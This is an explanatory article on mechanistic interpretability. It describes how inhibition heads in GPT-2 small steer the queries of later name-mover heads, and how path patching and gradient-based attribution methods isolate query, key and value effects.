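# How inhibition heads control where later attention heads look

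## How does an attention head decide where to look and what to copy?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it predicts the next token. Most of its parts work on one position at a time, but each layer also has multiple attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head gives every position up to the current one a weight, and researchers say it "attends to" or "looks at" the positions with large weights.

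A head's attention weights depend on what earlier parts of the network have computed, so an earlier head can change where a later one attends. An inhibition head is one whose output makes a later head attend less to some token. Most of the detailed evidence about inhibition heads comes from studies of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. These studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Following their evidence requires knowing what a head computes and where another head's output can enter that computation.

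### The residual stream

GPT-2 small keeps a running vector of 768 numbers for each position in the text. The vector starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its place in the sequence. In each of the 12 layers, 12 attention heads add their outputs to it, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that handles each position separately, adds its own. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

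*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Components only add to the stream, so every later layer can read what a component adds unless another component later adds the negative of it. The paper reports hints that a few heads and neurons do this. Head 7.9 (layer 7, head 9, both counted from zero) can therefore affect head 9.9 directly, without layer 8 passing anything on. Heads within the same layer do not affect one another. The original transformer design stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which gives the same total as splitting the matrix into one block per head and having each head add its own vector to the stream.

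### Queries, keys and values

A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which are learned in training. At each position, it multiplies the residual stream by the first three to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The query represents what the head looks for from that position. The key is what queries are matched against, and the value is what the head copies if it looks there.

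Take a destination position d, where the head is about to write, and a source position s, from which it might copy. The attention score is the dot product of the query at d and the key at s, divided by the square root of their length:

score(d, s) = (q_d · k_s) / √64

The division comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their dot product equals the number of entries in each vector, so its typical size grows with the square root of that number. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the gradients used in training extremely small, so they scaled the scores down to prevent this.

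The softmax function then turns the scores for one destination into attention weights:

weight(d, s) = exp(score(d, s)) / Σ_j exp(score(d, j))

The sum runs over all positions j up to and including d. Models like GPT-2 set the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero, so no prediction can use later text. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Elhage and colleagues observed that when no key matches, heads often attend to a default token, typically one with a small value vector, so that little gets copied.

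Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at d.

### The QK and OV matrices

Queries and keys are only a halfway stage. Writing x_d and x_s for the residual stream at the two positions, the dot product becomes

q_d · k_s = x_dᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s = x_dᵀ W_QK x_s

where the QK matrix, W_QK, is the product of the query and key weights. Only this product matters for attention. A short proof in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) makes the point: transform the query weights by any invertible matrix and the key weights by the transpose of its inverse, and every query and key changes while every score stays the same. A single entry of a query vector therefore means nothing by itself, and researchers study the QK matrix instead.

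The OV matrix, W_O W_V, does the same for content. It maps the residual stream at a source position to what the head would write if it put all its attention there. In GPT-2 small both matrices are 768 by 768, but *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) points out that their rank is only 64, because the head's queries, keys and values are vectors of 64 numbers. So most directions in the residual stream have no effect on a given head's query, and an earlier head can influence that query only by writing into the few directions the later head reads.

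Where a head looks and what it copies are separate questions. Elhage and colleagues illustrated this with a thought experiment in which a model with attention layers but no MLPs is run once to record its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, so the only nonlinear part of attention is the choice of where to look. If the model has MLPs, freezing the attention weights no longer makes the whole network linear, but each head's output is still a linear function of its input. A head whose OV matrix copies names correctly will copy the wrong name if an earlier component has changed its query so that it looks at the wrong one.

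### Splitting a score into contributions

The residual stream at any position is the sum of everything that earlier components have added there. Write the stream at the destination as a sum of vectors a_i and the stream at the source as a sum of vectors b_j, and the score splits into one term for each pair:

score(d, s) = Σ_i Σ_j (a_iᵀ W_QK b_j) / √64

For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each side has 119 contributions, ignoring biases: the token and position vectors, 108 earlier heads, and 9 MLPs. A single score is therefore the sum of 14,161 terms, some positive and some negative. An earlier head's contribution to the score through the query is the sum of all the terms that contain its output on the destination side.

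*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) builds a tracing method on this split. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split using features instead of whole components. Features are directions in the residual stream that represent describable properties.

Layer normalisation complicates this split of the score into terms. Before a layer reads the residual stream, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned linear map. The subtraction and the learned map can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, but the division can't, because the spread depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a multiplier that varies from case to case. If that multiplier is held at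 its value from a particular run, the terms add up to the score. But deleting a head's output changes the spread, which changes every other term. The split therefore describes a particular run, and is a poor substitute for removing a head and measuring the effect. It also traces the score back only one step, because each a_i is itself the product of earlier computation.

GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream as one more vector, so position needs little extra care. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so in effect the QK matrix differs for every distance between tokens. Franco and colleagues showed that one can rotate the residual stream vectors instead and keep a single QK matrix per head, provided the query and key weights are numerically well behaved. They checked this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

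### Query, key and value composition

An attention head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value matrices, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. Elhage and colleagues called this composition, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) restates the definitions. In query composition, the earlier head's output passes through the later head's query matrix and changes what that head looks for. In key composition, it passes through the key matrix and changes which queries a source position matches. In value composition, it passes through the value matrix and changes what the later head copies, but not where it looks.

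Value composition is the simplest of these mathematically. Two heads that compose through values act like one "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. If each head attends to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back. Query and key composition are more complicated because they change the attention pattern itself. A write to the query at one destination can shift the scores of all source positions, but only for that destination, while a write to the key at one source position shifts that position's score for every later destination.

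A later head's query, key and value matrices can all read an earlier head's output vector, and so can other heads. Deleting the earlier head and seeing the later one's behaviour change therefore doesn't show which route caused the change. To find out, researchers use path patching, which alters a head's output only along chosen routes.

The induction head, which continues repeated sequences, is the standard example of key composition. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends to the preceding "Aunt" and adds information about it to the residual stream at "Sally". In a later layer, that information becomes part of the induction head's key at "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches this key, so the head attends to "Sally", the word after the first "Aunt". Its OV matrix then raises the logit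 of "Sally" as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. They tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. A software bug had distorted their diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram shows the same key composition they had described, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

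*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified heads 2.2 and 4.11 in GPT-2 small as previous-token heads that act on the keys of induction heads. It found no significant effect through the induction heads' queries. Kamath and colleagues have since examined the "Aunt Sally" case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. There too, early heads carry "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. Later heads match partly on any name and partly on the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. The intervention covered roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, whereas the mechanism in the small models involves two heads.

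An attention pattern on its own explains little about why a head attends where it does. For example, an induction head's attention weights show that it attended to "Sally", but not that it would have attended elsewhere without the previous-token head.

### Competition between tokens

Suppose a head at the end of a sentence can attend to two names, Mary and John, whose scores are equal. Each gets a weight of 0.5, and the head copies an even mixture of the two. Now suppose an earlier head writes to the residual stream at the destination, changing the later head's query so that John's score falls by 2 and Mary's stays the same. The exponential of −2 is about 0.135, so Mary's weight becomes 1 / 1.135, or 0.88, and John's becomes 0.12. The later head now copies mostly Mary, even though Mary's key and score haven't changed.

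If the write had lowered both scores by 2, the attention weights would not have changed. Adding the same amount to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that only differences between scores determine attention.

GPT-2, for example, adds a fixed bias vector to every key, and a query's dot product with that vector is the same for all source positions. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) concludes that the key bias is redundant, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) treats this result as common knowledge. The query bias, however, has a dot product with the keys that varies across source positions, so it can make a head attend more to some kinds of token, whatever the current token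 is.

The effect of inhibition is therefore relative to the competing tokens. If John and Mary are the only two tokens competing, lowering John's score by 2 produces the same weights as raising Mary's by 2. With a third token, the weights differ. If all three start with equal scores, lowering John's by 2 gives John a weight of 0.06 and the others 0.47 each, while raising Mary's by 2 gives Mary 0.79 and the others 0.11 each.

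The effect of a change in score also depends on the starting attention weights. A drop of 2 in John's score raises the attention weight on Mary from 0.5 to 0.88, but if that weight is already 0.98, the same drop raises it only to 0.997. A large contribution to a score can thus have almost no effect on what the head copies. Franco and colleagues therefore rank contributions by their effect on the attention weight, taking all the competing positions into account. Kamath and colleagues split the scores themselves, and acknowledge that this does not directly explain the attention pattern, because explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it did not attend to the others.

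### The test sentence

Wang and colleagues studied a task in which this kind of competition decides the answer. They called it indirect object identification, and their example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Four positions in it have names:

| Position | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| IO | Mary | the indirect object, and the correct answer |
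| S1 | first John | first mention of the repeated name |
| S2 | second John | second mention of the repeated name |
| END | to | the last position, where the model predicts the answer |

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The researchers generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with everyday places and objects and names from a list of 100 English first names, all one token long. They used each template with the first two names in both orders, so a model that always picked the first name, or always the second, would fail on some of the sentences.

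Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name at END. A positive value means that the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the difference was positive 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so a component that raises both logits equally doesn't change it. Apart from the effect of the final layer normalisation, it is also a sum of separate contributions from each component's output at END.

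Copying names is not enough to produce such a preference. Adhikari trained very small transformers on a six-token symbolic version of the task. A model with one layer and one head attended about equally to the two names and gave each a probability of about 0.5, much like the undecided head in the example above. With a second head in the same layer, accuracy reached 100%, so this simplified task does not require one head to control where another looks. GPT-2 small still relies on such control. Some of its late heads copy the names they attend to, and inhibition heads in earlier layers write into those heads' queries at END.

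## How can an effect on the query be separated from effects on keys and values?

The simplest way to test whether a head matters is to replace its output and see what changes, a procedure usually called activation patching. Researchers run the model on the original prompt and on an altered version, and save the vectors that each component computes, called activations. They then rerun the original prompt with the head's output from the altered prompt in place of its own, and let the model compute everything that follows. If the logit difference falls, the head was helping the model prefer the correct name.

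The result of activation patching combines the effects of every route from the patched head to the output. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 7.9 is an inhibition head and head 9.9 is a later head that copies names. Changing 7.9's output at END can change the logits of the two names directly. It can also change 9.9's query, so that 9.9 attends to a different name, or 9.9's key and value at END, since a head can attend to its own position. MLPs and the heads in layer 8 also read 7.9's output and can pass the change on. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that activation patching therefore leaves it unclear whether a head affected the logits directly or through a later component.

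Routes with opposite effects can partly cancel. Wang and colleagues found that heads 0.1 and 3.0 affect the logit difference in one direction through the inhibition heads' values and in the opposite direction through their keys. Replacing the whole output of either head would show only the net effect.

In GPT-2, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so 7.9's output at END cannot change the keys at "Mary" or "John". If replacing that output changes how 9.9 divides its attention between the two names, the change must have come through 9.9's query. But the effect may have reached the query through another head or an MLP, and the change in attention may account for only part of the change in the logits.

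### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to measure one route at a time. The head whose output they replace is the sender, and the input they want to test is the receiver. With head 7.9 as the sender and 9.9's query as the receiver, the method takes four runs:

1. Run the altered prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the original prompt with 7.9's output from the altered prompt. Freeze every other head, which means overwriting its output with the value from step 2, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalisations. Compute 9.9's query from the resulting residual stream and save it.
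4. Run the original prompt once more, changing nothing except 9.9's query, which takes the saved value. Compute everything after it as usual, and compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified run.

In the last run, head 7.9 has its original output again, so it cannot affect the logits by any other route. Head 9.9 also has its original keys and values. It therefore copies a different mixture of the same values, and any change in its output comes from a change in where it looks.

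Freezing the other heads in the third run removes routes such as 7.9 to 8.6 to 9.9, but not routes through the MLPs of layers 7 and 8, because the method recomputes those. A "direct" effect in these experiments can therefore pass through an MLP, but not through another attention head. Merullo and colleagues describe a stricter version that freezes everything between sender and receiver, although they also recomputed the MLPs in their experiments. In the fourth run, later heads can respond to 9.9's new output, so the measured effect includes any self-repair, where later components compensate for the change.

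An experiment can have several receivers. Wang and colleagues computed a new query for each of the main name-copying heads with the other heads frozen, then inserted all the new queries at once. This ignores the influence of one receiver on another. In experiments where these interactions mattered, they went back to replacing whole outputs and recomputing the rest of the model.

They averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts and repeated the measurement for every possible sender. The senders with the largest effects then became the next receivers, so the search worked backwards from the output. *APP* (2025) automates this search by scoring all earlier heads against each receiver and keeping those that pass two thresholds. Heads further from the receiver must meet a stricter standard.

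### Keys and values as receivers

To test the effect on a key or a value, researchers save and insert that vector instead of the query. They also replace the sender's output at a different position, because a query belongs to the position where the later head writes, while a key or value belongs to a position it reads from.

| Receiver | Where the sender writes | What changes in the later head |
|---|---|---|
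| Query at END | END | The scores of all source positions, as seen from END |
| Key at S2 | S2 | The score of S2, as seen from END and other later positions |
| Value at S2 | S2 | What the head copies from S2, with the attention weights unchanged |

Wang and colleagues used all three kinds of receiver, but for the name-copying heads they tested only the queries. They reasoned that these heads' values mostly carry the token itself, and that the keys at the correct name, which comes early in the sentence, probably contain little information about the task. This reasoning is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their experiment shows that some heads act through the queries, but not whether others act through the keys.

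A key or value is available to every later position, so replacing it everywhere can have several effects at once. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) uses a narrower intervention on a model that produces two-digit answers. It replaces one input token's keys and values with those from another prompt, but only for attention from the positions that produce the answer. It leaves the queries at those positions unchanged.

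*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes. This made it possible to replace every route except those hypothesised to be important, and check whether the behaviour persisted. The paper tested the standard account of induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. On that account, an induction head's query carries the current token, its key carries information from a previous-token head, and its value carries the token at the position it attends to.

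The researchers tested each claim by replacing what all the other routes carried into that input with what they carried on randomly chosen text. A score of 100% meant that the model's loss (its prediction error) stayed the same on every example, and 0% meant that the claim did no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. The claim about values scored 64%, the one about keys 53% and the one about queries 49%. All three together scored 28%. The researchers then added routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, because those heads also carry information about the current token. This raised the score for values to 86% and for queries to 73%, but the score for keys rose only to 56%, which suggests that keys also contain information from further back in the text. Testing the whole head at once would not have shown that the keys were the least well explained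 of the three inputs once these routes were included.

### Choosing the altered prompt

Path patching measures the effect of a difference between two prompts, so it can find only components whose activations differ between them. Wang and colleagues replaced the names in each sentence with three random names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The grammar and the positions of the names stay the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing marks one of them as the wrong answer.

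They used the same kind of sentence when they removed heads from the model altogether, replacing a head's output with its average over many three-name sentences. An average over the ordinary test sentences would have removed too little, because all of them contain a repeated name and the average would still contain information about the repetition. Setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output.

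Merullo and colleagues, who studied the larger GPT-2 medium, altered the prompt differently. In one of their sentences, Matthew and Robert have fun at a school, and Robert then gives someone a ring. In the altered version, Matthew gives the ring, so one name still occurs twice but the correct answer changes from Matthew to Robert. A head that signalled only that some name was repeated would have much the same output on both prompts, so patching it would do little. Patching the same head could have a large effect if the altered prompt used three unrelated names. Swapping the names therefore tests which components carry the identity or position of the repeated name, while using three unrelated names also reveals components that detect the repetition.

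It also matters where the prompts first differ. GPT-2 computes each position only from that position and earlier ones, so all activations before the first changed word are identical. In the Matthew and Robert pair, the first change is at the second mention of a name. The queries at END differ between the two runs, but the keys and values at the first two names are the same, so patching them can't have any effect. A researcher who used only this pair could conclude that the queries matter and the keys don't, without having tested whether different keys at those names would have an effect. The three-name prompts avoid this problem by changing the first two names as well.

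For path patching in newer models, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also recommends changing as little of the prompt as possible and keeping the number of tokens the same. Its prompts describe a series of rotations, and angles such as 90 and 180 degrees may split into different numbers of tokens. The paper therefore changes only the direction of the final rotation.

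Researchers can also reverse the procedure by running the altered prompt and inserting an activation from the original. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes this as testing whether the activation is sufficient to restore the original behaviour, rather than whether it is necessary. The two directions can give different results.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

Exact patching is slow because each route needs its own run. The activations saved from the first two runs can be reused, but testing all 108 earlier heads against one query in layer 9 still takes 216 more runs for each pair of prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections between components in GPT-2 small at around 10,000.

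Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward run. The backward run computes gradients, which measure how much the logit difference, or another measure L, would respond to a small change in each activation. If a is an activation, the estimated effect of replacing it is

effect ≈ (a_altered − a_original)ᵀ ∂L/∂a

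with the gradient taken on the original prompt. The estimate assumes that L keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the original activation to the altered one.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to connections, or edges, between components. Their method, edge attribution patching, treats the residual stream entering a head's query, key and value calculations as three separate inputs, each with its own gradient. For a sender with output u, the estimated effect through 9.9's query is

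effect ≈ (u_altered − u_original)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_Q

where x_Q is the input used only for that query. Replacing x_Q with the key or value input gives the other two estimates. Each input is a sum of earlier outputs, so one gradient works for all the senders that feed into it. Unlike the path patching of Wang and colleagues, this method gives each MLP its own edges, so a route through an MLP does not count towards the direct edge between two heads.

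The estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the estimates and the results of exact patching, with an R² of 0.27. The slope of the fitted line suggested that the estimates were about twice the true effects. However, on two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates was better than an existing search based on exact patching at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Syed and colleagues recommend using gradients to narrow the search and then patching the remaining edges exactly.

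They also warn against measures whose gradient is zero on the original prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, is at its minimum there, so every estimated effect would be zero. The logit difference does not have this problem.

### When the softmax hides a query's effect

A similar problem arises when the softmax is saturated, meaning that one token already has nearly all of a head's attention. The gradient through the softmax is then close to zero, even if a large change in the scores would shift the head's attention to another token.

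Suppose a head gives Mary a weight of 0.98 and John 0.02 because an inhibition head has lowered John's score. Replacing the query with one that lacks the inhibition raises John's score by 5, which reduces Mary's weight to 0.25. But the gradient of Mary's weight with respect to John's score is −0.98 × 0.02, or about −0.02, so a linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.10, to 0.88. The estimated effect gets smaller as the inhibition on the original prompt becomes more complete.

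Errors like this are hard to catch. If an estimate is too high, exact patching of the top-ranked candidates will reveal it, but researchers may never test a component whose estimate is too low. Kramár and colleagues found many such cases among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Their corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for what comes after. For a query, it combines the altered query with the original keys to get new weights, and then estimates

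effect ≈ Σ_s (weight_new(s) − weight_original(s)) ∂L/∂weight(s)

In the example, this method would use the actual drop of 0.73 in Mary's attention weight. A head's output is linear in its attention weights when the values stay fixed, so the change in that output is also exact. Only the effect on later layers is still approximate.

Keys take more computation than queries because changing one key alters the attention weights of every later position. The computation grows with the cube of the prompt's length in a naive method, but Kramár and colleagues found a method in which it grows with the square. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. On a prompt that asked for the country of a given city, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in Pythia-12B's attention estimates.

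AtP\* also deals with effects that cancel. If a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. To address this, AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Kramár and colleagues tested how closely AtP\* agrees with exact patching, but not whether it recovers the circuits described in earlier work.

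These experiments replaced whole queries and did not identify which earlier head had changed them. Correcting the estimate for a single sender requires recomputing the softmax for every pair of sender and receiver. By the paper's formula, a 15-token prompt needs about eight times as many multiplications for edges into queries and keys. Edges into values need no correction because they do not change the attention weights. An alternative for edges, based on integrated gradients, combines gradients from several points between the original and altered activations. *Beyond Patching* describes it as a remedy for gradients that are flat on the original prompt.

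### Shared keys and rotary encoding

Many newer models rotate queries and keys according to position and share one set of keys and values across several heads, so replacing a shared key affects every head that uses it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching each head's result just before it is multiplied by W_O, but that again mixes the effects of the query, key and value.

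Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, patched queries, keys and values separately in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. Each layer has 32 heads, and every four share a set of keys and values. They replaced a head's query after the model had normalised and rotated it. The paired prompts lined up token by token, so the rotation was the same in both. For keys, they recomputed one head's scores for the image tokens, using its original query and the keys from the other image. The other three heads that shared those keys kept the originals. For values, they held the attention weights fixed and changed only what the head copied.

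The images showed four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the prompt asked for the letter inside one shape, such as the star. The second image had the shapes in a different order and contained different letters, and its prompt asked about another shape, such as the heart. The researchers chose the pairs so that each kind of transferred information would produce a different answer. They patched the heads at the word that named the shape:

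- With new queries in eight heads, the model gave the letter inside the heart in its own image in 81.0% of cases. The queries had carried the request.
- With new image keys for eight heads, it gave the letter from the panel where the other image had its star in 83.1% of cases. The keys had carried the layout.
- With both changes, it gave the letter from the panel where the other image had its heart in 95.0% of cases.
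- With new image values for a group of 16 heads, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases.

The letters still came from the original image, because other heads read them at a later position. To trace the connection between the two groups, the researchers replaced the outputs of the 16 earlier heads while holding the queries of 32 later heads at their original values. The model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases. When they held the queries of 32 random heads instead, the replacement still changed the answer as expected in 86.5% of cases. The earlier heads therefore acted through the later heads' queries, although the researchers patched whole groups and did not measure the effect of any single head on another.

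## Which heads steer the name mover heads in GPT-2 small?

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name backwards from the output. They began with the heads that affect the logits directly. One at a time, they replaced each of the model's 144 heads' output at END with that head's output on a three-name prompt, and let the change reach the final residual stream without passing through any other head. If a head contributes to the preference for the correct name, replacing its output should lower the logit difference.

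Five heads in the last three layers stood out. Replacing the outputs of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while replacing those of 10.7 and 11.10 raised it because these negative heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues called heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 name mover heads. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The more attention they put on a name, the more their output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They copy names in general, so their preference for the correct name must come from where they attend.

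### The heads that change the query

Wang and colleagues next searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They had set aside the values and keys by argument, without patching them. Their argument about keys can be made stronger for the choice between the two names. "Mary" and the first "John" both come before the second "John", so their keys are the same whichever name the sentence goes on to repeat, and can't carry information about which name to avoid. These keys may still help a name mover find names among the other words, and the key at the second "John" could carry information about the repetition. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) later traced the name movers' key side at the correct name to heads very early in the model.

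The search found four heads whose effect on the queries significantly changed the logit difference: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four into the name movers' queries at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the correct name. They concluded that these heads normally reduce attention to S1, and named them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

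This experiment shows that which name the name movers attend to depends on what the four heads write into the query. It doesn't show whether the four heads lower John's score or raise Mary's, since either change would shift attention from John to Mary.

Wang and colleagues also removed the four heads from a reduced model in which only the heads they considered relevant to the task were active. The logit difference fell to 0.24, which is close to no preference. When they left one of the four in place, the difference was 1.01 for head 8.10, 0.92 for 7.9, 0.86 for 8.6 and 0.43 for 7.3. Each head therefore contributes to the logit difference, but no single head has as much effect as all four together.

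He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, reached a similar result by another method. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in which of the two names was repeated, which swapped the correct answer. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at END with those from the other prompt and counted how often the model switched to the other prompt's answer. Across 2,048 prompt pairs, replacing the output of any single head in GPT-2 small switched the answer at most 7.3% of the time, and replacing the outputs of any two heads did so at most 46.6% of the time.

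He and colleagues then took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them. The 14 included all four inhibition heads, name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and five backup heads, which can take over the copying when the name movers are removed. No subset of fewer than three heads switched the answer more than 90% of the time, and the only subset of three that did consisted entirely of inhibition heads. This is probably because many later heads read what the inhibition heads write, so changing three of them redirects several copying heads at once. However, the experiment replaced the heads' whole outputs, so the evidence that the effect runs through the name movers' queries still comes from path patching.

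Because each inhibition head has a small effect by itself, automated searches can miss some of them. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) applied edge attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate, to the same task and kept only about 6% of the model's connections. Some of the inhibition heads scored too low to be included. Their hybrid method uses the estimates only to discard the lowest-scoring connections, then learns which of the rest it can remove while keeping the output close to the full model's. This method recovered all four heads. It took 1,579 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the estimates alone and 2,921 seconds for learning without them.

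Gu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the way the heads work together. A saturated softmax could also make the estimates too small, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### What feeds the inhibition heads

The inhibition heads write at END and attend from there to S2, the second "John", with an average attention weight of 0.51. They do not attend directly to S1, the first "John", even though the name movers then avoid that position. Information about S1 must therefore have reached S2 before the inhibition heads read from S2.

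To find which earlier heads affect the inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with the inhibition heads' queries, keys and values as receivers. The values mattered most, and four heads writing at S2, the second "John", had a significant effect through them. Two of these, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 to the first "John", and they called these duplicate token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to the word after the first "John", "went" in the example. This is the attention pattern of an induction head, and it depends on what the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 write at "went".

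These heads behave the same way outside the task. Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the previous occurrence of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that occurrence, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 were the two that attended most to the preceding token.

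The induction heads have an unusual role in this task. Normally, an induction head would favour "went" after the second "John", but here the inhibition heads use the induction heads' output at S2 to steer attention away from a name. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output serves this purpose. They also did not have time to check whether the duplicate token heads' QK matrices match identical tokens.

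Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, help the model by affecting the inhibition heads' keys at S2, but their attention is harder to interpret. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 and to words in between. Head 5.9 attends to the word after S1 and to tokens before it. Head 5.8 attends most to the first token in the text and second most to the word after S1, which gets a weight below 0.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that these three heads amplify the signal that the others supply through the values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 work against the correct answer through the keys.

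No head had a significant direct effect through the inhibition heads' queries. The main connections are therefore:

| Heads | Write at | Attend mainly to | Act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | the word after S1 | S1 | the induction heads' keys |
| Duplicate token: 0.1, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | the inhibition heads' values |
| Induction: 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | the word after S1 | the inhibition heads' values |
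| Inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | the name movers' queries |
| Name mover: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | the logits |

### Testing the whole circuit

These heads, the three that act through the keys, two negative heads and eight backup heads add up to 26. Wang and colleagues called them a circuit, meaning a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. To test it, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages over three-name sentences. They did the same to the 26 heads at positions where their account gave them no role, so only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position stayed active. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so by this measure the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

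The MLPs were still running in this test, so the figure doesn't mean that 26 heads can do the task alone. Replacing the first MLP's output with its average reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the later MLPs did little damage, but removing all of them left a logit difference of −1.1.

The 87% also depends on how the test is done. The circuit describes connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, instead replaced the connections outside the circuit. When they also limited the circuit's connections to the token positions in the original account, the median score was well over 100%. This means that the circuit gives the correct name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, so it must be missing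 connections that reduce that lead.

Scores also varied widely between sentences, even with the same method. They were higher when the repeated name came first. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit and the model therefore behave differently on many sentences, which the average doesn't show.

A circuit can also match the model's performance while leaving out part of the mechanism. For example, if a model has two mechanisms that can each do the task alone, a circuit containing only one of them would score perfectly. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should still have similar logit differences.

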